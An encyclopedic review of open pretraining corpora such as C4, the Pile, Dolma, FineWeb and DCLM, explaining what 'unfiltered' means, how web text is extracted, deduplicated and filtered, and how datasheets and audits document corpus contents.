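# Open, unfiltered pretraining corpora as baselines for studying language model behaviour

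## What is an unfiltered pretraining corpus?

A pretraining corpus is the text from which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict how a passage continues. Most of the text usually comes from the web, and developers clean it by removing garbled pages, duplicates, obscenities and sometimes material they consider dangerous. A corpus is called unfiltered if its developers skipped some of this cleaning. They almost never skip all of it, and papers differ on which part "unfiltered" refers to. Researchers use unfiltered corpora to find out what a safety filter does. They train one model on the full corpus and another on the same corpus minus whatever the filter removes, then compare the two. "Unfiltered baseline" can mean either the model trained on the full corpus or the corpus itself.

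### From web text to chatbot

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("tokenizer" might become "token" and "izer"). Researchers also measure corpus size in tokens. In pretraining, the model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. Nobody labels passages as true, rude or dangerous. The model learns whatever patterns help it predict the next token, so leaving out a kind of text might change what it learns or how it behaves.

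Developers now often train on trillions of tokens, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), far more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Filtering experiments are smaller. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, about 80 per parameter, to test whether removing certain biology texts keeps a model from learning information related to biological weapons.

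Pretraining on such a corpus produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, warns that *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, its baseline from that study, often repeats itself and does not follow instructions. The group suggests testing it with structured benchmarks.

Many developers end base-model training with a short stage called midtraining, or annealing. The term "midtraining" has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. Usually, as *ReMiT* (2026) describes, the mix shifts from general web text towards better text with more code, science and reasoning, while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) drops quickly towards zero. Developers also use this stage to adapt the model to longer inputs, according to a survey by Mo, Shi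 and colleagues (2025), *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, midtraining took 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, and a collection of scientific papers supplied 23 per cent of those 50 billion. A technical subject filtered out of only the web text could return during midtraining, so a filtering experiment has to account for both stages.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, which also teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and 270,000 pairs of answers in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. The conversations came to about 4 billion tokens, under one per cent of what the base model had already been trained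 on. Although post-training is small by comparison, it can mask a difference between two base models or add a new one. Researchers therefore leave it out, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their main baseline, or give every model the same post-training, as Tice and colleagues did.

### What the filters take out

Most large corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Some of the processing that follows is meant only to make the text usable. One program extracts readable text from each page's HTML and another guesses the language, and both steps discard material. For example, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, built from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, contains only pages that a language detector rated as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

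Deduplication removes exact and near copies of documents. This makes a model less likely to recite its training text and leaves a more varied corpus, as Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DataComp-LM*. DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a public testbed for comparing ways of selecting training text, and its corpora appear throughout the filtering literature.

Quality filters aim to remove text that is badly written, uninformative or machine-made. Simple filters check sentence length, punctuation and repetition. Others use a classifier, a small model that scores each document by its resemblance to a set of good examples, so the choice of examples strongly affects which documents are kept. OpenAI's examples for GPT-3 included Wikipedia and books, while Meta's for the first Llama were pages that Wikipedia articles cite.

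*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) distinguishes filters that define what to remove, on the assumption that the rest is usable, from filters that define what to keep and remove everything else. A list of banned words removes a document about beekeeping only if the document contains one of those words. A classifier that keeps only text resembling an encyclopedia or a helpful answer can reduce the amount of text about beekeeping or virology without anyone having considered either topic.

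Toxicity filters use a word list or a classifier to remove profane, explicit, insulting or threatening text. Longpre and colleagues used the Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and tried cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.3. They stress that "toxic" here means only that the classifier flagged a document, and a human reader might disagree with it.

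A filter can also target one subject. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of biology keywords, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. Tice and colleagues targeted text about AI, and their word list flagged 9.3 per cent. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise method, in which training skips only the tokens that a classifier has flagged as biomedical and still uses the rest of the document.

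Filters for toxicity and filters for dangerous subjects both count as safety filters. This classification is by purpose, but a filter of one type can also affect what another type targets. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in their corpora scored higher for quality than documents with little toxicity, so a quality filter may increase the share of toxic text rather than reduce it.

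### Three meanings of "unfiltered"

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) tests whether C4's cleaning rules helped by also training a model on a version of the corpus made without them. The paper calls this version "unfiltered" but acknowledges that the text had still passed through a language detector, which sometimes rejects English that does not read like natural prose. The unfiltered version was still much larger, at 6.1 terabytes compared with 745 gigabytes for the cleaned one.

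In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) later published three versions of C4 for download, so readers can see how much each stage of cleaning removes.

| Version of C4 | Filters it has passed | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "NoClean" | English only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| "NoBlocklist" | English, deduplication, quality rules | 395 million | 198 billion |
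| Full C4 | the same, plus a list of banned words | 365 million | 156 billion |

Deduplication and the quality rules removed about 86 per cent of the tokens. The word list then removed another 42 billion, roughly a fifth of what was left. A researcher who objects to censorship would take "unfiltered" C4 to mean the row of the table without the word list, while one who objects to any selection at all would take it to mean the row before any of these steps.

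In the broadest sense, an unfiltered corpus is all the text extracted from the pages a crawler collected. DCLM-Pool, which contains 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, is unfiltered in this sense, and Li, Fang and colleagues describe it that way. Training on raw text produces a weaker model, however. In the C4 experiment, the model trained on the unfiltered version did worse on every task than the model trained on the cleaned version.

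In a narrower sense, a corpus is unfiltered if nobody has run a safety filter to remove offensive or dangerous text, even if they have filtered it in other ways. Longpre and colleagues used C4 without its banned-word filter as an unfiltered baseline of this kind, although it had already been filtered for English and quality and they had deduplicated it again. The Pile, their other starting corpus, fits this definition less well because its compilers picked its 22 sources by hand and left others out as too toxic or explicit, which can have the same effect as a safety filter.

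In the narrowest sense, an unfiltered corpus is one that still contains the text the experiment will remove. O'Brien and colleagues call their baseline unfiltered because it contains the biology text, although its DCLM source had already been deduplicated and reduced by a quality classifier to the top-scoring tenth of documents. Tice and colleagues later added their own midtraining to the same unfiltered model and used it as the baseline for an unrelated filter in a study of text about AI.

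C4 shows how much the label "unfiltered" depends on the comparison. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used C4 as the clean, non-toxic corpus to which it added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. Apart from a difference in word-list filtering, the same corpus has therefore served as the unfiltered text in one experiment and the clean text in another. Neither team was mistaken, because each was describing the corpus relative to the other one in its own experiment.

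From here on, "unfiltered baseline" is used in its narrowest sense, to mean that the corpus still contains the subject under study, unless the text specifies a raw crawl or the absence of any safety filter. The term has this meaning in most experiments that compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and the comparison doesn't require the corpus to be unfiltered in any other way.

It does not show how much of the subject the earlier filters had left in. The token-filtering experiments, for example, started from FineWeb-Edu, a selection from the larger web corpus FineWeb, because the researchers needed enough biomedical text for a decent baseline. Even models of 1.8 billion parameters trained on ordinary FineWeb had done poorly on the relevant tests. That selection had increased the share of biomedical text, the subject under study. Another quality filter could just as well reduce it,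 and removing what remained would then appear to have very little effect. A filter's effect depends on the corpus it is applied to, so it could be larger or smaller on the raw web.

### Why the baseline has to be open

Researchers need the corpus to check a developer's claim that a model was trained on unfiltered text, or that a filter removed only dangerous material. Dodge and colleagues, for instance, examined the documents that C4's word list had excluded and found that it disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. They could not have learned this from a description of the filter as a list of obscene words.

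Access also determines who can rerun an experiment. C4's creators had published scripts for recreating it, but running them cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues put up a copy for download. Training models costs even more. Each base model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, Nvidia's data-centre processors. A public baseline saves the next team some of that expense and gives sceptics the same starting point as the original researchers.

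Access to the corpus also lets researchers look for possible causes of a model's behaviour. Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model tended to favour "Jewish" over "Arab" when asked which of two people had some good or bad trait. They then counted the sentiment-bearing words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group, and found that 73.2 per cent were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent for "Arab". This match does not prove that the corpus caused the bias. To test that, researchers would have to change the text and retrain the model, which also requires access to the corpus.

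Open weights provide only part of what such work requires. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define an open-weight model as one whose complete parameters, tokenizer and architecture are public, with enough code to run it on any input. Researchers who run the weights directly avoid several problems of studying a chatbot through a website, where a refusal might come from hidden instructions or a separate program that screens the answers rather than from the model, and where the operator may change the model without notice. But if the model fails a question about viruses, it may never have seen the answer in training, or it may have learned the answer and later learned to withhold it. The weights alone often can't show which, so Michaelov and colleagues say that questions about the role of training data often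 call for the data itself or for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training.

A fully open model comes with its training data and code, and usually with its checkpoints. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people often call models "open source" when they are only open-weight, as with Meta's Llama models. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria. None of the 27 open-weight releases met the criteria for replicable data or for access to training code, and all 14 of the more open ones met both. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that this contrast is partly built in, because access to data and code helped determine how they grouped the releases. Less predictably, only three of the 14 more open releases described the mix of subject domains in their corpus to the required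 standard, and none described the mix of languages. Outsiders who need this information have to work it out from the data themselves.

Michaelov and colleagues count Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM among the most open models, and developers continue to release new ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers every training dataset for download, with versions and licences. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major training stage, along with the training code and data mixtures. Outsiders can recreate a mixture only while the datasets it names stay online. *Instella* (2025) reported that earlier fully open models with 3 billion parameters scored well below open-weight ones on hard benchmarks. But Instella-MoE, which uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, matches or beats open-weight models of comparable active size.

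## How are open web-scale corpora built?

Developers of open corpora put Common Crawl's pages through mostly the same steps. They extract the text, identify its language, drop pages from blocklisted sites, apply simple rules about length and punctuation, remove duplicates, score the remaining text with a classifier and mix it with text from other sources. Only the blocklists, and in some corpora a toxicity classifier, target harmful text. The other steps can still remove much of the harmful text, since a modern pipeline may discard more than 98 per cent of what the crawler collected.

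### From web page to plain text

Common Crawl, a non-profit, has archived the public web since 2008. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the collection at over 300 billion pages and says it grows by 3 to 5 billion each month. The crawler doesn't log in to websites, so it misses a lot of social media. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Even a raw crawl therefore contains little of what people write in closed groups, which probably includes some of the worst material online.

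Common Crawl publishes each crawl in three formats (*Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, 2026): WARC (the raw response from the web server, including the HTML), WAT (metadata) and WET (plain text, already extracted). WET files take the least work to use, but they are cluttered with menus and cookie notices. For *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) instead extracted text from the WARC files with a program called jusText, because this gave cleaner text. Most later corpora were also extracted from WARC files, but with other programs: Resiliparse for DCLM and trafilatura for FineWeb.

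An extractor has to separate a page's main text from the clutter around it, and it can easily discard the comments under a news story. This may remove abusive text even when no one intended to filter it. Many pages also have little text to begin with. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined 194.9 billion page captures from 71 crawls between 2019 and 2026. Only 58 per cent were successful downloads from which the extractor trafilatura could recover at least 500 characters.

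Next, a language detector assigns each page a language and a confidence score. FineWeb's cut-off for English is 0.65, while C4's is 0.99. A higher cut-off removes more text in slang, dialect and chat, because detectors work best on standard English. An English-only corpus also excludes harmful text in other languages, which matters if someone later tests the model in Russian or Arabic.

### Blocklists and rules

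Developers who want to keep pornography out of a corpus usually start with web addresses, since a program can check an address without processing the page. The first filter in Dolma 3, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), drops every page from a long list of spam and adult sites (*Olmo 3*, 2025). RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus whose rules the DCLM team reproduced, used a list of 4.6 million domains.

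A blocklist is a safety filter, although corpora that use one are often treated as unfiltered. It removes pages by domain rather than by content, so it can exclude sexual health advice on a listed domain and keep a racist essay on an unlisted blogging site.

C4's banned-word filter checked the text of each page and discarded the whole page if it contained a single entry from the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". FineWeb and DCLM did not use this rule. It still applies to part of Ai2's first Dolma corpus, because C4 was one of that corpus's sources.

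Heuristic filters, which are rules about a document's form, remove far more text. Dolma 3's rules drop documents that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, contain repeated text, or include common spam phrases. Together with the address blocklist, the language check and some sentence-level clean-up, they cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, a loss of 84.6 per cent.

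*FLUX* (2026), another pipeline for web text, reports separate counts for its filters on 10,000 files from a 2025 crawl. Two filters that search for forbidden strings within a web address removed 343 and 396 documents, while a rule about lines ending in an ellipsis removed 708,916 documents. The address counts cover only those two string searches, but they illustrate that a punctuation rule can remove far more documents than a rule meant to catch harmful content.

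Some of these rules have predictable side effects. C4's developers discarded every page with a curly bracket to remove stray JavaScript, which also removed most pages about programming. A limit on symbols could remove malicious code or chemical notation, and a limit on repetition could remove an abusive chat log. The document and token counts that developers publish don't show how often this happens, because they aren't broken down by subject.

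### Removing copies

Web crawlers return to the same pages, and websites copy each other, so a crawl contains many duplicates. The Dolma 3 pipeline removes them in three passes. The first pass computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each document and keeps one document per hash. This removed 67 per cent of the documents and left 12.8 billion.

The second pass looks for documents that differ only slightly, for example in a header or footer. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of short word sequences in two documents, their similarity is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. Gao and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of documents in the Pile would have taken several hundred thousand years.

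Developers therefore use a shortcut called MinHash. A program uses a hash function to convert every sequence in a document to a number, and records the smallest. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this with several hash functions gives an estimate of that similarity. The program then needs to compare only documents whose numbers match. For the Pile, Gao and colleagues used ten hash functions and a similarity threshold of about 0.5, and found that 26 per cent of their Common Crawl documents were duplicates. In Dolma 3, MinHash deduplication removed another 23 per cent of the web documents and kept the most recently crawled version of each document.

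Dolma 3's third pass works inside documents. It finds repeated strings of 500 bytes or more, such as a site's standard footer, and deletes the extra copies. This removed 14 per cent of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

Deduplication seldom removes an idea from a corpus, but it changes how often the idea appears in the training data. It reduces a terrorist's manifesto copied across a thousand websites to one copy, just as it does a product description. Anyone studying how the amount of harmful text affects a model needs to know whether that text was counted before or after deduplication.

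More deduplication can make a model worse. When the FineWeb team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, removed duplicates across all crawls, about 10 per cent of the oldest crawl remained. A model trained on that remainder did worse than one trained on the text they had removed. The team settled on removing duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in FineWeb many times.

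A possible reason is that people copy good text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that filtering web data favours documents that share text with other documents, so deduplicating afterwards partly undoes the filtering. Ai2 also regards the number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but for Dolma 3 it removed the copies first and later repeated the documents that its classifier scored highly.

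### The Pile: choosing sources by hand

Before web pipelines became this elaborate, EleutherAI built the Pile, which contains 825 GiB of text (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes) from 22 sources, most of which are not general web crawls. Gao and colleagues wanted a more varied corpus than Common Crawl, with plenty of academic and professional writing. They repeated the sources they considered best, so one pass through the whole Pile includes some of them two or three times.

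| Kind of text | Sources | Size (GiB) | Passes | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Pile-CC, OpenWebText2 | 290 | 1 to 2 | 28.1% |
| Biomedicine | PubMed Central, PubMed Abstracts, NIH ExPorter | 111 | 2 | 17.8% |
| Books | Books3, Project Gutenberg, BookCorpus2 | 118 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 15.0% |
| Code and technical discussion | GitHub, Stack Exchange, Ubuntu IRC, Hacker News | 137 | 1 to 2 | 14.2% |
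| Law and patents | FreeLaw, USPTO Backgrounds | 74 | 1.5 to 2 | 9.8% |
| Other academic papers | ArXiv preprints, PhilPapers | 59 | 2 | 9.3% |
| Other | OpenSubtitles, Wikipedia, DeepMind Mathematics, EuroParl, YouTube Subtitles, Enron Emails | 36 | 1.5 to 3 | 5.8% |

A source's share of the training text is its size times its number of passes, divided by the sum of that product over all sources. PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, has 90.27 GiB of text and two passes, so it contributes 180.55 GiB of the weighted total of 1,254.20 GiB. This raises its share from 10.9 per cent of the unweighted text to 14.4 per cent of the weighted text. Wikipedia makes up only 1.5 per cent of the weighted text, even with three passes, the maximum.

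Gao and colleagues set these weights by judgement, favouring academic text and giving small sources extra passes so that they would have some effect. As a result, almost 18 per cent of the training text is biomedical, so a filter for dangerous biology has much more relevant text to screen than it would in a plain sample of the web.

Several sources were filtered for quality using votes. OpenWebText2 contains pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. The GitHub data comes from repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from other users), and the Stack Exchange data from answers with at least three upvotes. Gao and colleagues took only stories from Hacker News, a forum for programmers and founders, that moderators had not flagged for possible misconduct. The moderators had applied this mild safety filter years before anyone assembled the corpus.

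Gao and colleagues filtered the web portion, Pile-CC, with a classifier that compared each page with OpenWebText2 and gave it a score s between 0 and 1. They then selected pages using a random method that OpenAI had devised for GPT-3, rather than a fixed cut-off. The method keeps a page if a random number exceeds 1 − s, which with their setting happens with probability 1/(2 − s)³. A page with a perfect score is always kept, and one with the lowest possible score has a one in eight chance. They kept 24 per cent of the pages overall, including a small sample of those the classifier rated worst.

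They ran no toxicity filter over the text. In their view, developers of a general-purpose corpus should document troubling content rather than eliminate it, since what counts as unsuitable depends on the use. But they did exclude some entire sources. They left out the US Congressional Record, which goes back to the 1800s, because they found a large amount of extremely racist material in it. They also collected and processed the stories on Literotica, a site for erotic fiction, but decided not to include them. They left out fan fiction too, mainly for practical reasons.

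To test the Pile, Gao and colleagues trained three models with 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 GB of text each. One model was trained on a sample of the Pile, one on raw English Common Crawl, and one on CC-100, a version of Common Crawl whose developers had removed pages too similar to Wikipedia or too different from it. They measured how well each model predicted the Pile's test text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The Pile model scored 0.94, the best of the three, as expected for a model tested on the corpus it was trained on. More surprisingly, the model trained on the filtered CC-100 scored 1.33, worse than the 1.13 of the model trained on the raw crawl.

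CC-100 did better than the raw crawl on a benchmark of Wikipedia articles. Gao and colleagues suspect that the filter made the corpus too uniform. If so, a quality filter can remove whole kinds of text from a model's training data while improving the model's results on tests that resemble the text the filter selects.

### RedPajama-V2, Dolma and FineWeb

Later corpora are larger and consist mostly of web pages. Together AI, a cloud computing company, released RedPajama-V2 in 2023 from 84 crawls in five European languages. It has about 30 trillion tokens after deduplication. Its developers left most of the filtering to users and attached more than 40 measurements to each document, including its length, its share of repeated text, how many words it contains from the banned-word list used for C4, and whether its website appears on a blocklist. A researcher can use these to remove every page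 with a banned word, or to keep only those pages. This makes the corpus well suited to comparing filters, although the text has already gone through language detection and been sorted into three tiers by its resemblance to Wikipedia, and the measurements cover only the top two tiers.

The original Dolma, which Ai2 released in 2023, has 3 trillion tokens of English from web pages, code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, public-domain books and Wikipedia. Its developers chose to filter web text for quality with rules instead of a classifier. They did use classifiers to filter for toxicity, training one to detect hateful language and another to detect sexual or obscene language. Both were trained on a public dataset of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The pipeline removed the flagged passages rather than entire documents.

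Ai2 tried a strict cut-off for these classifiers that would have removed roughly 30 per cent of the text, but it needed the tokens and chose a lenient one that removed about 6 per cent. Even this filtering makes Dolma a poor unfiltered baseline for research on toxic text, but the corpus is still usable for subjects the classifiers were not built to detect.

FineWeb came out in 2024 with 15 trillion tokens of English from 96 crawls, and Hugging Face has since added newer crawls. Its only safety filter in the usual sense is a blocklist of adult sites, although the pipeline also masks email and IP addresses. The developers chose most of the remaining rules by training small models on text filtered with and without each rule and keeping the rules that improved benchmark scores. For FineWeb-Edu, a smaller selection, they had the model Llama 3 rate about 460,000 pages for educational value from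 0 to 5, trained a classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 8 per cent of FineWeb.

*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) distinguishes three common types of model-based filter. One uses a language model as the judge. Another, used in CC-100, selects text that is neither too easy nor too hard for a reference model to predict. The third, used in DCLM, selects text that resembles a chosen set of examples.

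### A worked example: DCLM

Li and colleagues built DCLM-Pool, which has 240 trillion tokens in about 200 billion documents, and filtered it to make DCLM-Baseline. They first applied the rules from RefinedWeb, including its blocklist, and then removed duplicates within separate portions of the pool. This left around 40 trillion tokens, or 16 per cent. They then scored the remaining documents with a classifier and kept the top 10 per cent, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. DCLM-Baseline has just under 4 trillion tokens, about 1.6 per cent of the pool, in 3 billion documents.

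The classifier is a fastText model, which is simple enough to process billions of documents on ordinary processors. It assigns a list of numbers to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages these lists over the document, and converts the average into a probability that the document belongs with the good examples. The model uses almost no information about word order, and its score does not measure whether the document's claims are true.

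Li and colleagues trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4, and from popular answers on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. The other half were random documents from the partly filtered pool. A high score therefore means that a page uses words typical of helpful explanations.

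This could affect different kinds of harmful text in opposite ways. A thread of insults looks nothing like an answer from GPT-4 and will probably score badly, while a clear explanation of how a virus evades the immune system may score very well. Researchers who use DCLM as an unfiltered baseline, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their biology experiments, therefore start with a corpus in which explanatory text is far more common than on the web. That may make DCLM good for studying dangerous knowledge but less good for studying abuse.

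Developers have a strong reason to select this heavily. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* found that, for the same total number of training tokens, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline can produce a better model than one pass over the ten-times-larger corpus that existed before the classifier was applied. So a developer who cares only about benchmark scores may prefer to repeat a tenth of the web text and leave out the rest.

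### Dolma 3: mixing by experiment

Dolma 3's developers sorted its 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality levels, which gave them 480 groups. Their quality classifier is a fastText model like DCLM's. Its examples of good text are the two sets DCLM used plus two collections of chatbot conversations, so it comes a little closer than DCLM's classifier to testing whether a page resembles a chatbot's answers.

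To decide how much of each topic to include, they trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens from a different random mixture of topics. As a rule of thumb, they trained five models per topic, or about 120 for the 24 web topics. For each benchmark task, they fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its mixture, and then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. They capped each topic's share so that its text would repeat no more than about four to seven times.

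The chosen mixture contains far more science, mathematics and software development than the web does. In a test with models of 1 billion parameters, it improved predictions by an average of 0.056 bits per byte across 54 tasks, though predictions got slightly worse on 13 of them. Ai2 worked out these web proportions on DCLM-Baseline because its own web text wasn't ready yet, and assumed they would also work for that text.

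One of the 24 topics is "Adult Content". The blocklist had already removed known adult sites, and the same optimisation determined the share of the remaining adult content as for politics or science. Erotic fiction and angry forum threads do little to improve scores on mathematics, code and general knowledge benchmarks, so developers have little reason to include them. A corpus can therefore lose such text without anyone recording the loss as a safety decision.

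Within a topic, better documents appear more often. In an example from *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40 per cent of documents are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. The finished mixture, Dolma 3 Mix, has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 per cent come from web pages, 6.9 per cent from code and 2.6 per cent from web pages about mathematics. At most 3.15 billion of the original 252.6 billion web documents remain, or about 1.2 per cent.

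Another 13.6 per cent comes from academic PDFs, which Ai2 collected with its own crawler. Ai2 started with 238 million files and kept 108 million after extracting their text, removing duplicates, and filtering for quality and personal information. The personal information filter took document type into account, since a researcher's name and employer are acceptable in a conference paper but not in a bank statement. This filter removed 4.9 per cent of the files it was applied to. The PDFs matter for research on dangerous knowledge because a filter applied only to web pages would miss 805 billion tokens of academic text.

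### Synthetic text and the newest corpora

*Olmo 3* describes the text in Dolma 3 Mix as natural, meaning that the developers did not use a model to generate any of it. The web pages run up to the end of 2024, so chatbots presumably wrote some of them. In the midtraining mixture, by contrast, about 57 per cent of the 100 billion tokens come from sources that Ai2 labels synthetic, including mathematics problems, rewritten code, worked reasoning and question-and-answer pairs.

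Much of this text began as human writing. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini produced 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions from posts and comments on academic Reddit forums. Another 10 billion tokens are Python code that a model rewrote to improve its style and efficiency. Rewriting could act as an extra safety filter, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests might soften or omit offensive material. Unlike a blocklist's removals, which are recorded, these omissions are very hard to find without comparing the rewritten passage with the original.

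Ai2 tested synthetic text before including it. It typically trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens of the new text and 5 billion of web text, then compared it with the same model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Question-and-answer pairs from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus improved several scores, but four other kinds of synthetic text from that corpus did worse than ordinary web pages, and Ai2 left them out.

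Nemotron-CC includes synthetic text in the main pretraining stage. Of its 6.3 trillion tokens, 4.4 trillion are original web text and 1.9 trillion, or 30 per cent, are model-generated, so the corpus as a whole is not a sample of the web. A researcher could use it as an unfiltered baseline in the narrow sense, provided the subject under study remains after both the selection and the rewriting.

The Common Pile (2025) moved away from the web for legal reasons. The original Pile went offline, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes the new corpus as its replacement. Its 8 terabytes of text are all in the public domain or openly licensed, and include government documents, old books, scientific papers and code. Its developers trained their own models on a filtered version, after removing toxic passages with the same two classifiers used for the first Dolma. The licence requirement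 probably keeps out more toxic text than the classifiers do, because few people attach an open licence to an abusive comment.

Other recent projects have extended web corpora beyond English. FineWeb2 covers more than 1,000 languages, and *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* describes FineWeb2-HQ, a more selective version for 20 of those languages. HPLT 3.0 (2025), from a European project, combines Common Crawl with pages from the Internet Archive, so it is one of the few large corpora that don't depend on a single crawler. Hugging Face also released FinePDFs, which contains about 3 trillion tokens from PDF files, a format that web pipelines usually skip.

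The intermediate releases may be the most useful for research on safety filters. DCLM-Pool is available as well as DCLM-Baseline. Ai2 has published the 9-trillion-token pool behind Dolma 3 Mix and a sample of about 150 billion tokens for smaller experiments. Researchers can use the pool to check whether a subject was scarce on the web or became scarce during selection, and can restore some of the removed text.

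| Corpus | Year | Size | Sources | Quality filter | Safety filter | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | 156 billion tokens | One crawl | Rules | Banned-word list | Download, with and without the word list |
| The Pile | 2021 | 825 GiB | 22, chosen by hand | Classifier for web pages; votes and stars elsewhere | None on the text; some sources left out | Original taken offline |
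| RedPajama-V2 | 2023 | 30 trillion tokens | 84 crawls, five languages | Measurements for users to apply | Measurements only | Download |
| Dolma | 2023 | 3 trillion tokens | Web, code, Reddit, papers, books, Wikipedia | Rules | Two toxicity classifiers | Download |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion tokens at release | 96 crawls | Rules | Adult-site blocklist | Download |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | Just under 4 trillion tokens | Common Crawl | Rules, then top 10% by classifier | Blocklist | Download, with raw pool |
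| Common Pile | 2025 | 8 terabytes | Public-domain and openly licensed text | Varies by source | Toxicity classifiers in the filtered version | Download |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 2025 | 5.93 trillion tokens | 76% web, 14% academic PDFs, code, mathematics | Rules, classifier, repetition of the best text | Spam and adult-site blocklist | Download, with pool and small sample |

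## How are the corpora documented, and what do audits find in them?

Researchers need more than a list of the filters developers applied to know how much hate speech, virology or personal data a corpus contains. Some developers describe the contents in a datasheet, a document they publish with the data. Outside researchers audit the text itself by counting phrases, running classifiers and reading samples. They have found millions of phone numbers, the answers to popular tests and a filter that removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English. Many of the figures are rough because the classifiers often make mistakes. Researchers can recheck the figures only while the corpus is available, and the original Pile has gone offline.

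### What a datasheet records

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018. A datasheet is a set of answers to standard questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected and processed it, who maintains it, and what legal or ethical problems it raises. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, answered these questions for the Pile, often source by source. Some answers matter a lot for filtering experiments. For example, the compilers left out about a third of the entries in PubMed Abstracts because the title or abstract was missing or malformed, so the Pile's biomedical text has a gap that safety filtering did not cause.

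The answers about harmful content are much weaker. Asked whether the text might offend or threaten a reader, Biderman and colleagues answered "probably" for every source except the code and the mathematics problems. They expected the Pile to contain sensitive personal data but didn't know how much. Their answer to whether a reader could identify individuals was "Not applicable", which is hard to defend for a corpus that includes half a million emails from Enron employees. Nobody had notified the people concerned or given them a way to withdraw. Biderman and colleagues explain that they could not systematically check so much text.

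It also contains mistakes. It gives the Pile's size as 211 million documents before any source is repeated, but the entries for the 22 sources add up to only 146 million. The higher figure probably includes the repeats, since it is close to the 210.6 million documents that *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) counted in a version of the Pile that includes them. Two entries still have the placeholder "[date]" where the collection date should be.

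### How to search trillions of tokens

Reading a random sample works well for finding common content but badly for rare content. If 5 per cent of documents contain insults, a sample of 10,000 will include about 500 of them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents that found only one page made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated text. A random sample of a million documents would almost certainly have missed it. The same problem affects research on dangerous knowledge, where a handful of documents could matter.

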